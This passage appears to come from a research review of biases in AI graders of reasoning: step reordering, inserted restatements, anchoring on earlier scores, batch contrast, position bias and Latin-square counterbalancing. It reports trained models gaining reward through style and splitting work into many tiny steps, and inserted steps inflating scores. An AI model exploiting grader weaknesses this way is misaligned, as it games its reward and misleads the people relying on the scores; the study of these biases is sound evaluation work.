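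If a PRM forecasts success, as the one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) does, that is another valid reason for its scores partway through a trace to change with the order of the steps, even in a correct solution. The two worst-affected PRMs both forecast success. Math-Shepherd learned from Monte Carlo labels, and Skywork estimates the chance of success at each step. Neither reason justifies a change in the score of a final step that stays in place. That score would therefore measure order effects more cleanly than the mean, but *EST-PRM* doesn't report it.

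Some of the reorderings also broke the logic. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered traces, covering all the kinds of change the study tested, and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid traces they found, but no one checked most of the others. If the rate is the same among the unchecked traces, several hundred invalid reorderings could remain among the 4,687, and a good grader should mark those down even if the final answer is still right. If a PRM scored the invalid versions of correct traces no higher than wrong traces, its correlation would fall by about a tenth. That is roughly 0.04 for Math-Shepherd, far less than its actual drop of 0.152, but for Qwen and DeepSeek it would be about as large as the entire drop.

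Reordering the steps of a proof can leave it valid but make it much harder to follow. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) rearranges formal proofs so that readers have fewer intermediate results to keep in mind. In one proof about prime numbers, the standard order introduces a result 47 steps before anything uses it. People and models usually write a premise shortly before they need it, but reversing a solution can put the premise far from the step that uses it.

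Language models have shown a similar sensitivity to order when solving problems. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that changing the order of the premises could lower the accuracy of models of that time by more than 30%. The models did best when the premises came in the order in which a proof would use them. A PRM trained on naturally ordered solutions may likewise grade less accurately when the order is unfamiliar. That would still be an order effect, but it would come from awkward presentation rather than a preference for early or late positions.

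### What the pooled results hide

The results can't distinguish primacy from recency, because Shihab and colleagues combine all three strategies in one figure per PRM. Suppose a strong opening step makes a PRM score later steps higher. Moving the best step to the front would then raise the trace score and moving it to the back would lower it, so the pooled average change could be close to zero. Separate results for each strategy would have shown the effect. Shihab and colleagues suggest that Math-Shepherd and Skywork mix a step's content with its absolute position, but a moved step also gets new neighbours, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of neighbours.

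Two of the strategies also depend on the PRM under test, because its scores determine which step moves. Different PRMs therefore graded different reorderings of the same traces, and the gaps between PRMs partly reflect which steps each one scored highest. The critic gave no step scores, and the paper doesn't say whose scores determined which steps moved in the traces it graded.

Every planted error began near the middle of a trace, so the results don't show whether reordering does more to hide early errors or late ones. Shihab and colleagues also describe a control experiment that shuffles steps at random and ignores dependencies, but they don't report its results, which could have shown whether the PRMs respond to logic. If a PRM's correlation fell no more when shuffling broke the logic than when reordering preserved it, the PRM would be reacting to disruption in general.

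### Rewording without reordering

Changes in wording alone barely move PRM scores on ordinary solutions. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, had GPT-4o alter solutions or their questions in eight ways and recorded how much two PRMs changed their scores. One change reversed the order within a single step, turning "He had 2 apples and got two more, so he has 4" into "He has 4 apples, since he had 2 and got two more". The table gives the average change, with the standard deviation in brackets:

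| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
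| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |

The first four alterations keep the meaning and have small effects. If random noise caused Skywork's loss in *EST-PRM*, the noise would need a standard deviation almost as large as that of the original scores. With an original standard deviation of 0.2, the noise would need one of about 0.19, roughly three to four times what rewording produced.

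The comparison is rough because the experiments turned step scores into trace scores differently. *EST-PRM* took the mean, while Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest for Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues also hand-checked only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5 and discarded any with other flaws, which may make the PRMs look slightly more stable than they are. GPT-4o's rewordings read smoothly, whereas *EST-PRM* moved steps without rewriting them. The results make general sensitivity to wording an unlikely explanation for the reordering effect, but they don't rule out sensitivity to clumsy transitions.

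In an earlier experiment, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*) removed parts of the input and measured how the final-step score changed. Removing the question altered the ranking of solutions less than removing the first half of the steps. They concluded that reward models mostly score solutions on internal coherence. If PRMs do this, they might well penalise an unusual order even when the logic is intact. But removing the first half of the steps also removes real premises, so some of the resulting change in ranking is justified.

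Scores that are stable on ordinary solutions may become less stable once a model is trained to maximize them. Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model with the smaller Skywork-1.5B as its only reward. On new problems, the model's average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. Training could increase sensitivity to order in the same way. *EST-PRM* does not rule this out, because it used only simple, fixed rearrangements that no model had learned to exploit.

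### Added steps and confident phrases

*EST-PRM* also inserted sentences that restate earlier results, such as "Let me restate: a is now defined". This lengthens the trace and pushes later steps further back. If m added steps have an average score of r_ins, and the k original steps have an average of r̄, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (r_ins − r̄)

The mean therefore rises only if the restatements score higher than the average original step. For example, adding two restatements at 0.98 to three steps that average 0.883 raises the mean to 0.922. The formula assumes that the original steps keep their scores, but these may change because a PRM has the added text in its input when it scores later steps.

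| Grader | Loss of correlation, added steps | Scores up by over 10%, added steps | Loss of correlation, confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.128 | 22.4% | 0.011 |
| Skywork | 0.048 | 11.8% | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.093 | 38.8% | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.089 | 47.6% | 0.015 |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.010 | not reported | 0.006 |
| RLHFlow | −0.059 | 1.9% | 0.002 |

Added steps lowered correlation most for Math-Shepherd, but they inflated scores most often for Qwen and DeepSeek, which reordering had affected less. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so extra length alone doesn't explain the drop of 0.128 from added steps. Starting steps with phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition" had little effect on any grader, consistent with the small effects of rewording.

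*ScalePRM* (2025) found that when part of the training reward was the average step score, models learned without help to split simple operations into many tiny steps and so received more good marks. This is a version of the added-steps trick, so it supports the finding about added steps but not the one about reordering.

### Detecting reordered traces

Shihab and colleagues tried three ways to detect altered traces, all on Math-Shepherd:

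| Method | Reordered traces caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the PRM with a critic | 34% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Penalise length | 22% | 5% | 0.63 |
| Compare with typical scores | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |

AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen altered trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The overall figures also cover changes other than reordering, such as added steps. The first two methods caught only 19% and 13% of those cases, respectively.

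Comparing a trace's score with typical scores doesn't detect reordering, because a reordered trace still gets an ordinary score. The other two methods need the original trace's score, which users don't have if they receive only the reordered version. They could create another ordering and compare the two scores, but that would be a different method.

The best method's definition is also puzzling. It takes the lower of the PRM's and the critic's scores for the altered trace, and flags the trace if this is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original. If the critic gives an inflated trace a 0, the lower score is 0 and the method misses the trace. The method should also never flag an unaltered trace, because the lower of the two scores can't be higher than the PRM's score. The paper doesn't explain how the 6% of false alarms arose.

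### Later work

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the reordering result. The closest later experiment is in *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shuffled the lines of a model's reasoning and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. *CRoS* treats a large drop as a sign that the answer depends on the reasoning, and rewards it in training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 46.8% of problems in five unseen sets of puzzles, compared with 41.8% for one rewarded only for correct answers.

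Yu and colleagues treat sensitivity to order as desirable, whereas *EST-PRM* counts it as a weakness. The two views are compatible because Yu and colleagues' shuffles ignore dependencies and often put a conclusion before its premises, which should make the answer less convincing. But their measure would also reward a drop in the answer's likelihood caused only by an unfamiliar order. Because it tracks that likelihood rather than a grader's step scores, it neither confirms nor contradicts the PRM results.

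Anyone attempting a replication would first have to find out which Skywork model *EST-PRM* tested. Shihab and colleagues list a version with 8 billion parameters, but Xu and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both used versions with 1.5 and 7 billion.

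## How earlier scores and verdicts pull later ones

AI graders often change their scores when they can see earlier ones. If the earlier score was for the same piece of work, the new score usually moves towards it, which is called assimilation. If the grader is working through a batch of separate items, its scores more often move away from the earlier ones, which is called contrast. A step in a reasoning trace is both part of one solution and an item in a list, so it is hard to predict which way a step grader's scores would move. The evidence comes from graders of whole answers, documents and proposals.

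### How an earlier verdict reaches the next one

A discriminative PRM usually doesn't receive its earlier scores as input. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, for example, the model scores each step at a marker that is the same whether the score was 0.9 or 0.1. But each position can still draw on internal states from earlier positions, including the states that led to the earlier scores. The states behind a low score for step 2 could therefore also lower the score for step 3. Whether this happens in trained PRMs is unknown.

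Earlier verdicts can influence later ones more directly in generative PRMs and critics, because the verdicts they write stay in their input. *ScalePRM* includes one model that writes only a list of verdicts and another that gives its reasons before each verdict, so the second model's input also includes its earlier reasons. Training may do little to discourage this influence. Fan and colleagues reward their grader only for its verdict on the whole answer, so the reward does not directly penalise one step label for influencing the next.

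A critic that stops at the first error has accepted every step before the one it is judging, so the only earlier verdicts that can influence its next one are acceptances. Assimilation, a pull towards earlier verdicts, would make it miss more errors late in the trace, while contrast, a pull away from them, would make it raise more false alarms there. Either effect could be mistaken for a bias caused by the step's position.

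Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that a critic can already lean toward accepting or rejecting a step before it starts to discuss it. Their critics wrote one paragraph per step. The researchers collected 16 checks of each flawed solution and kept the solutions for which at least one check accepted everything and at least one found the error. They compared the critic's internal state just before the paragraph on the wrong step between these two kinds of checks. Adding the average difference to the state at each paragraph break made the critic stricter, so it caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

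All 16 checks of a solution start from the same input, so any difference in the state at that point must come from what the critic has already written. That could include its earlier verdicts, but it could also be their wording or the amount of detail. (The averages also pool many solutions, so some of the difference may reflect the solutions themselves.)

### Earlier scores for the same work

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a prior score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts, following instructions to make them competent but not exceptional. There were five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

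The models scored every text under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The revision prompt added that the text was a revision. The prior-score prompt also gave an attempt number and a supposed earlier score, which was a random number between 0 and 3.99 and so always below the 4 required for acceptance. With 100 calls per condition at each of four settings for randomness, the experiment produced 185,271 valid judgments.

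The table compares the prior-score prompt with the baseline:

| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
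| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven models shifted down, two of them only barely. Larger models did not consistently shift less, though the 3-billion-parameter Llama moved far more than the 8-billion one. The downward shift was not limited to scores near 5, which had little room to rise. Of 60 combinations of model and text with baseline averages from 3.0 to 4.5, 50 fell, and the average change was −0.227.

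This looks like assimilation, because the prior scores were mostly lower than the ones the texts would otherwise have received. But the experiment included no high prior scores, so the judges may have moved towards the number or become harsher towards any work that had already failed. The prior-score prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score.

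The texts were also whole answers, not steps. Code review is probably the closest of the four tasks to checking a solution, and its scores fell the least, by 0.047 on average compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other tasks. This is mildly reassuring for step grading, but the result comes from five texts, and the models differed widely.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested whether the size of the prior score mattered. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 when it included a prior score. Adding a prior score changed the first digit of GPT-4.1's score from a probable 5 to an almost certain 4. Prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 all had almost the same effect on that digit. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

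The near-flat response may not be general. The first digit is a coarse measure, because a rise from 4.1 to 4.6 leaves it unchanged. The size of the anchor clearly mattered on a summarisation task, where GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for every extra point in the prior score. That adds up to 0.77 points between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9, more than the average drop of 0.43 on the same text.

The same study tested GPT-4.1 on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. This task is closer to a step verdict because the judge had to choose one of three labels. A smaller model had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when its prompt included the old label. Telling it only that it was looking at a revision did not lower the correction rate (23.0%).

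Most of the repeated mistakes can't be due to anchoring, because GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label 65.8% of the time even without seeing it. Seeing the label raised that to 81.5%. For another 219 messages, the experimenters replaced the smaller model's correct label with a wrong one, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label.

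An AI judge's later scores also seem to move toward its earlier ones when it gives the same text several scores in one output. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The correlation alone doesn't show that the first score pulled the second, because a judge with a strong overall impression might give similar scores even in separate outputs.

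Changing the order of the qualities gives better evidence. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated coherence first, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.400. This fell to 0.359 when coherence came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. The summaries and the question were the same, so this is a modest order effect.

### Asking for reasoning or warning the judge

The obvious remedies are to make the judge reason before it scores or to tell it to ignore the earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both on GPT-4.1. The results for the summarisation task were:

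| Prompt | Average at baseline | Average with prior score | Change | Change per extra point in prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Reason through each criterion | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |
| Ignore earlier scores | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Reasoning made the problem worse on both measures. The judge wrote its analysis of each criterion with the old score already in view, so the analysis was not an independent starting point. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but scores still dropped overall. GPT-4.1 seems to have ignored the number while still marking down a text that came with a failing record.

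The warning worked better on the compliance data. When the judge saw a deliberately wrong label, its accuracy fell by 7.8 points under the standard prompt and by 5.5 points when it reasoned first. With the warning, accuracy didn't fall at all. But the warning only partly helped on messages that the smaller model had mislabelled. The old label still lowered GPT-4.1's correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%, and from 36.9% to 22.5% with reasoning.

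Both prompts made GPT-4.1 better at correcting mistakes in general, so even with the old label in view, it corrected about as many as it did under the standard prompt with the label hidden. A team that looked only at the final correction rate could wrongly conclude that the new prompts had removed the anchoring, when much of it remained.

A warning is therefore worth testing on a particular grader, but it isn't a dependable fix. Leaving the old score out of the prompt avoids the problem. That is easy when the score is stray metadata, but harder when a critic writes all its step verdicts in one output.

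### Earlier items in the same batch

Contrast appears most clearly when a grader judges separate items one after another. In search evaluation, assessors rate how well documents answer a query. Falk Scholer and colleagues found in 2013 that human assessors tend to judge later documents by a standard set by earlier ones, an effect called threshold priming.

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on models that are now old. They put either irrelevant or highly relevant documents before documents with a known relevance of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, then had each model score the whole batch in one output. Over ten queries, GPT-4o gave the same documents an average score of 1.67 after four irrelevant ones and 1.08 after four highly relevant ones. With eight documents in each half of the batch, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.77.

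LLaMa2-70B showed contrast in short batches, scoring later documents lower after highly relevant ones (1.65 against 2.04), but in the longest batches it scored them slightly higher (1.75 against 1.70). The experiment changed the earlier documents along with their scores, so a later document might have looked worse beside excellent ones even if the model hadn't scored those.

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared scoring passages in batches with scoring them one at a time. GPT-4o's scores were similar either way, while Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro scored passages much lower in a batch, except those at the very front. When the experimenters split the list into smaller batches, scores peaked at the start of each one. Because the peaks moved with the batch boundaries, the passages themselves can't explain them, but either contrast or a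 preference for first place could. GPT-4o's stability here doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because that experiment deliberately put documents from one extreme of quality first.

*Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompting the judge to adopt a personality would reduce priming. The most effective personality depended on the model. A prompt for high openness reduced priming in all eight test settings for Llama-3-70B but in only two for GPT-3.5. The experiment didn't measure accuracy. This is a serious gap because a judge that gave every document the same score would show no priming.

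*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether one verdict affects the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance.

Part of that gap may be simple arithmetic. Each proposal appears once per batch, so accepting a good one leaves a slightly weaker set to come. If a judge always gave each proposal the same verdict, this alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding deal with this by fitting a model that includes the quality of each proposal. In simplified form,

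logit P(accept) = θ + βy + γ + u

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]. Here θ is the proposal's quality, y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it didn't, γ applies only to the first proposal in a batch, and u is how lenient the judge is in that batch. A negative β means contrast. It was negative for all three judges, at about −0.53 for Gemini and −1.06 for Claude. For Claude and GPT-5.4-mini, verdicts further back also mattered. When the experimenters collected 100 new batches, the fitted models predicted 34 of 36 measures of how verdicts followed one another.

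The formula also shows which verdicts are most at risk. The table applies the two values of β to items that a judge would accept 99%, 90% or 50% of the time after a rejection:

| Acceptance after a rejection | After an acceptance, β = −0.53 | After an acceptance, β = −1.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 90% | 84% | 76% |
| 50% | 37% | 26% |

A judge often changes its verdict on an item when it is undecided, but rarely when it is sure. If step critics behave the same way, earlier verdicts would matter little for a step like 5 − 1 = 4 and much more for a doubtful inference in a hard proof. However, nobody altered the earlier verdicts in this experiment, so although the model shows a pattern that remains after allowing for quality, the verdicts themselves may not have caused it.

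A long grading history can also change grades in no clear direction. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports, either in separate sessions or in one long session that kept the earlier reports, grades and feedback. Grades differed significantly between the two methods. Reversing the order of the long session did not significantly change the overall level of the grades, but it did change the ranking of the students. Separate sessions put 41.7% of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth, compared with 33.3% and 25.0% in the two long sessions. These are probably 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, so they are weak evidence that separate sessions are more accurate.

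### Reference scores that are meant to help

Sometimes people add an earlier score on purpose. A judge may have no reference for how good a response has to be to earn 7 out of 10, and a scored example could help it use the scale more consistently.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four responses to a question and should give the best one the highest score. GPT-5.4 scored each response in a separate call, with its reasoning mode off. Before the response being scored, the prompt included another question, a response to it, and the score GPT-5.4 had given that response.

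| Reference example | Accuracy, one call per response | Accuracy, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Poor response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From a different category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The gains with one call are small (the margin of error on the 71.7% is about 2.1 points), and they disappear when the judge averages eight calls. Lail and Markham suggest that the example helps the judge use the scale more consistently, and that averaging already removes most of the same noise. An example from a different category worked as well as a good response from the same category. This fits their explanation, since an example from a different category can't teach the judge much about the task.

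The design also makes an anchor relatively harmless. All four responses to a question had the same reference example, so if it lowered every score by half a point, the ranking would stay the same. A critic's earlier verdicts change from one step to the next, so they may not shift every score equally. Even an equal shift would matter for a PRM that flags any step below a fixed cut-off. A scored example might still help a step grader, for instance by showing how large a gap in an argument counts as an error, but the study didn't test that.

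### Changing a verdict without changing the steps

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have changed a critic's verdict on one step while keeping the steps fixed. That experiment is needed to show whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. It wouldn't be hard to run on an open model, because the experimenter can write the start of the critic's output, with the changed verdict in it, and let the model continue.

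Take the short trace a = 2 × 3 = 6, b = 5 − 1 = 4, a + b = 10. The experimenter starts the critic's output with a verdict on the first step, marking it "correct" in one version and "incorrect" in the other. The critic then judges b = 4, which doesn't depend on a. The size of the pull is

β = logit P(accept b | a marked correct) − logit P(accept b | a marked incorrect)

A positive value means assimilation and a negative one means contrast. The critic's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" would give a finer measure than its final choice. Repeating the test on a version with the error b = 5 − 1 = 3 would show whether the earlier verdict affects how well the critic distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones or only how readily it rejects steps.

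The sum a + b = 10 should go into a separate analysis because it uses a. A harsher verdict on b = 4 is much harder to justify. The first step is the same in both versions, so the critic has the same evidence about the solver in each, even if a solver who made one mistake is more likely to make another.

If a planted verdict is plainly wrong, such as one that marks 2 × 3 = 6 incorrect, the critic may correct it or become erratic. A more natural test would use doubtful steps on which the critic's verdict varies from run to run. Repeated checks in the hidden-state experiment by Zhou and colleagues show that such steps exist. The experimenter could save both verdicts on a step, remove the accompanying reasons so that only the verdict differs, and let the critic continue from each. Longer traces with one, three or seven earlier verdicts would show whether the pull grows as verdicts accumulate.

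Because a discriminative PRM has no written verdict to alter, the nearest equivalent would be to replace its internal state at an earlier step's marker with the state from a trace where that step scored low, then see whether the scores of later, independent steps change. This test isolates the effect of the earlier score less well, because the state also contains information about the step itself.

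## Order of candidates and rubric items, and how counterbalancing handles it

AI graders that see several items in one prompt often favour an item because of its place in the list. In step grading, this can happen when a critic chooses between two candidate next steps, compares two whole traces, or scores a step against a list of criteria or score options. Unlike the steps of a trace, these items can appear in any order, so an experimenter can reorder them to measure the effect and average much of it out. Most of the evidence comes from graders that judge whole answers.

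### Comparing two candidates

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 AI judges in more than 150,000 comparisons, using 22 tasks and answers from about 40 models. They measured how often a judge repeats its verdict on the same prompt (repetition stability), how often it picks the same answer after the answers swap places (position consistency), and how evenly its inconsistent verdicts are split between the first and last places (preference fairness). A judge that guesses on hard pairs will often contradict itself after a swap without preferring either place, so a low consistency score alone doesn't show position bias.

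Shi and colleagues concluded that chance could not explain the bias they found, and that it varied widely between judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on their length.

An average over many questions can hide position bias if a judge favours the first response on some questions and the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is close enough to half to be due to chance. Yet each judge showed a significant position effect on 24 of the 29 questions when they were analysed separately.

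The test closest to comparing reasoning traces is *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 250 pairs has a correct proof, written for the proof checker Lean, and an incorrect one. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write such proofs, picked it 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it chose the first proof almost regardless of which one was correct.

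Ulusan and colleagues give credit only if a model is right in both orders. Under this rule, Opus scores 59.8% and the DeepSeek model scores 9.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score far below that suggests that the judge strongly prefers one position, not that it prefers bad proofs.

More recent models still have the problem. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with a methodological flaw. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text. Models then chose the sounder version of 1,858 proposals, once in each order. The table shows how often five of them were right in only one order:

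| Model | Right in one order only | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% |

When models were right in only one order, it was often the one with the original proposal first. Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models tested, was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. These shares probably overstate how inconsistent the models would be on ordinary pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed items that some models solved in both orders.

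Another model read the models' reasoning in the cases where they were right in only one order. It found that the correct verdict usually rested on the planted flaw (92.0% of the time for Opus 4.6), so the models were not just picking whatever came first. They seem to notice the flaw in one order and excuse it in the other. For example, one model objected to leaving certain failures out of a win rate when the original came first, but praised the same exclusion when the original came second. Even when they got both orders right, the Opus models tended to reason for longer and report less confidence if the original came second.

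Scoring each proposal separately removes this order effect, but it made every model less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, lost the least accuracy. A model that sees only one version has to find the flaw without being able to compare the two versions and work out the consequences of the difference. A critic that scores candidate steps one at a time probably faces a similar trade-off, although a wrong calculation may be easier to find in isolation than a weak experimental design.

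### Score options and criteria

Position bias can arise even when there is only one text to grade. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that a judge with a scoring guide is answering a multiple-choice question, since it has to pick one score description from a list. They asked six open models to rate stories, summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and showed the five descriptions in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in each place, so a judge without position bias would pick from each place 20% of the time. On the summaries, four of the judges chose as follows:

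| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model, so a correction that works for one judge could make another worse. Prompting the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced the bias by about 1%, and prompting it to check step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the options as prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Even the best prompt, which added a worked example for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by only about a third.

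The order of the criteria matters too. When a judge scored several qualities in one prompt, moving a quality up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality. The largest shift was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B. Stureborg and colleagues found the same kind of order effect in GPT-3.5. A critic that rates a step for arithmetic, logic and usefulness in one prompt could have the same problem.

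These shifts can change which candidate wins. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues replaced scores from the usual option order with averages over ten orders, the top-ranked of four candidates changed on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may reflect broken ties rather than reversed preferences, because judges that give whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often rate two candidates the same, and an average over ten orders can separate them.

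Answer order had only a small effect in one test of a judge that scores reasoning steps. In *MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), models explain how two things, such as an armadillo and Kevlar, are connected. The judge divides each explanation into steps and scores each step for plausibility, distinctness and knowledge. Shuffling the answers changed scores by an average of 0.087 when the judge scored each answer as a whole and 0.156 when it scored the steps, which Huang and colleagues call negligible.

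For whole answers, a change of 0.087 is small, about 2% of a scale from 0 to 4. The step-based scores have no fixed maximum, so a change of 0.156 is harder to interpret. On one of the benchmark's two tasks, the nine models averaged between 1.14 and 1.61, so 0.156 is about a tenth of their scores. On the other, they averaged between 0.21 and 0.64, and the same change would be about a quarter of even the highest average.

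### Designs for counterbalancing

The simplest way to balance the order of two candidates is to show the grader both orders. With more items, the most thorough method is to use every order, but the number of orders grows from 24 for four items to 720 for six.

A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are items. Each item appears exactly once in each place. For four candidate steps A, B, C and D, the easiest one to construct moves the front item to the back each time:

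| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Order 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Order 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Order 4 | D | A | B | C |

Suppose the candidates deserve scores of 6, 7, 5 and 4, but the judge adds 1.5 points to whatever comes first and 0.5 to whatever comes last. It would then give these scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
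| Order 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Order 3 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Order 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If the grader used only the first order, A would beat B, although B is better. Averaging across the orders raises every candidate's score by the same 0.5 points, so the ranking and the gaps between scores are correct.

In this square, C comes right after B in three of the four orders, which is a weakness if the judge shows contrast and marks an item down after a good one. If any candidate that directly follows B loses 2 points, C loses 1.5 points on average while A and D lose nothing. C's average falls to 4.0, below D's 4.5, and the ranking is wrong again.

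The Williams design, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, is a Latin square that also balances this carry-over from the preceding item:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each candidate still appears once in each position, and now also comes directly after each of the others once. A, C and D each follow B once and lose 0.5 points on average, so their ranking relative to one another and the gaps between them are correct. B can't follow itself, so it loses nothing and its lead is half a point too large. With an odd number of items, the design generally needs two squares, which doubles the number of orders. It also balances only the immediately preceding item, which may not be enough if a judge's verdicts depend on several earlier items.

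*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* ordered its criteria by rotating a list and its reverse, so carry-over from one criterion to the next could affect those results. If the list for summaries was coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, coherence sometimes came right after consistency or relevance but never right after fluency. Part of the apparent position effect could therefore come from which criterion was scored just before, particularly as the judge writes its scores one after another.

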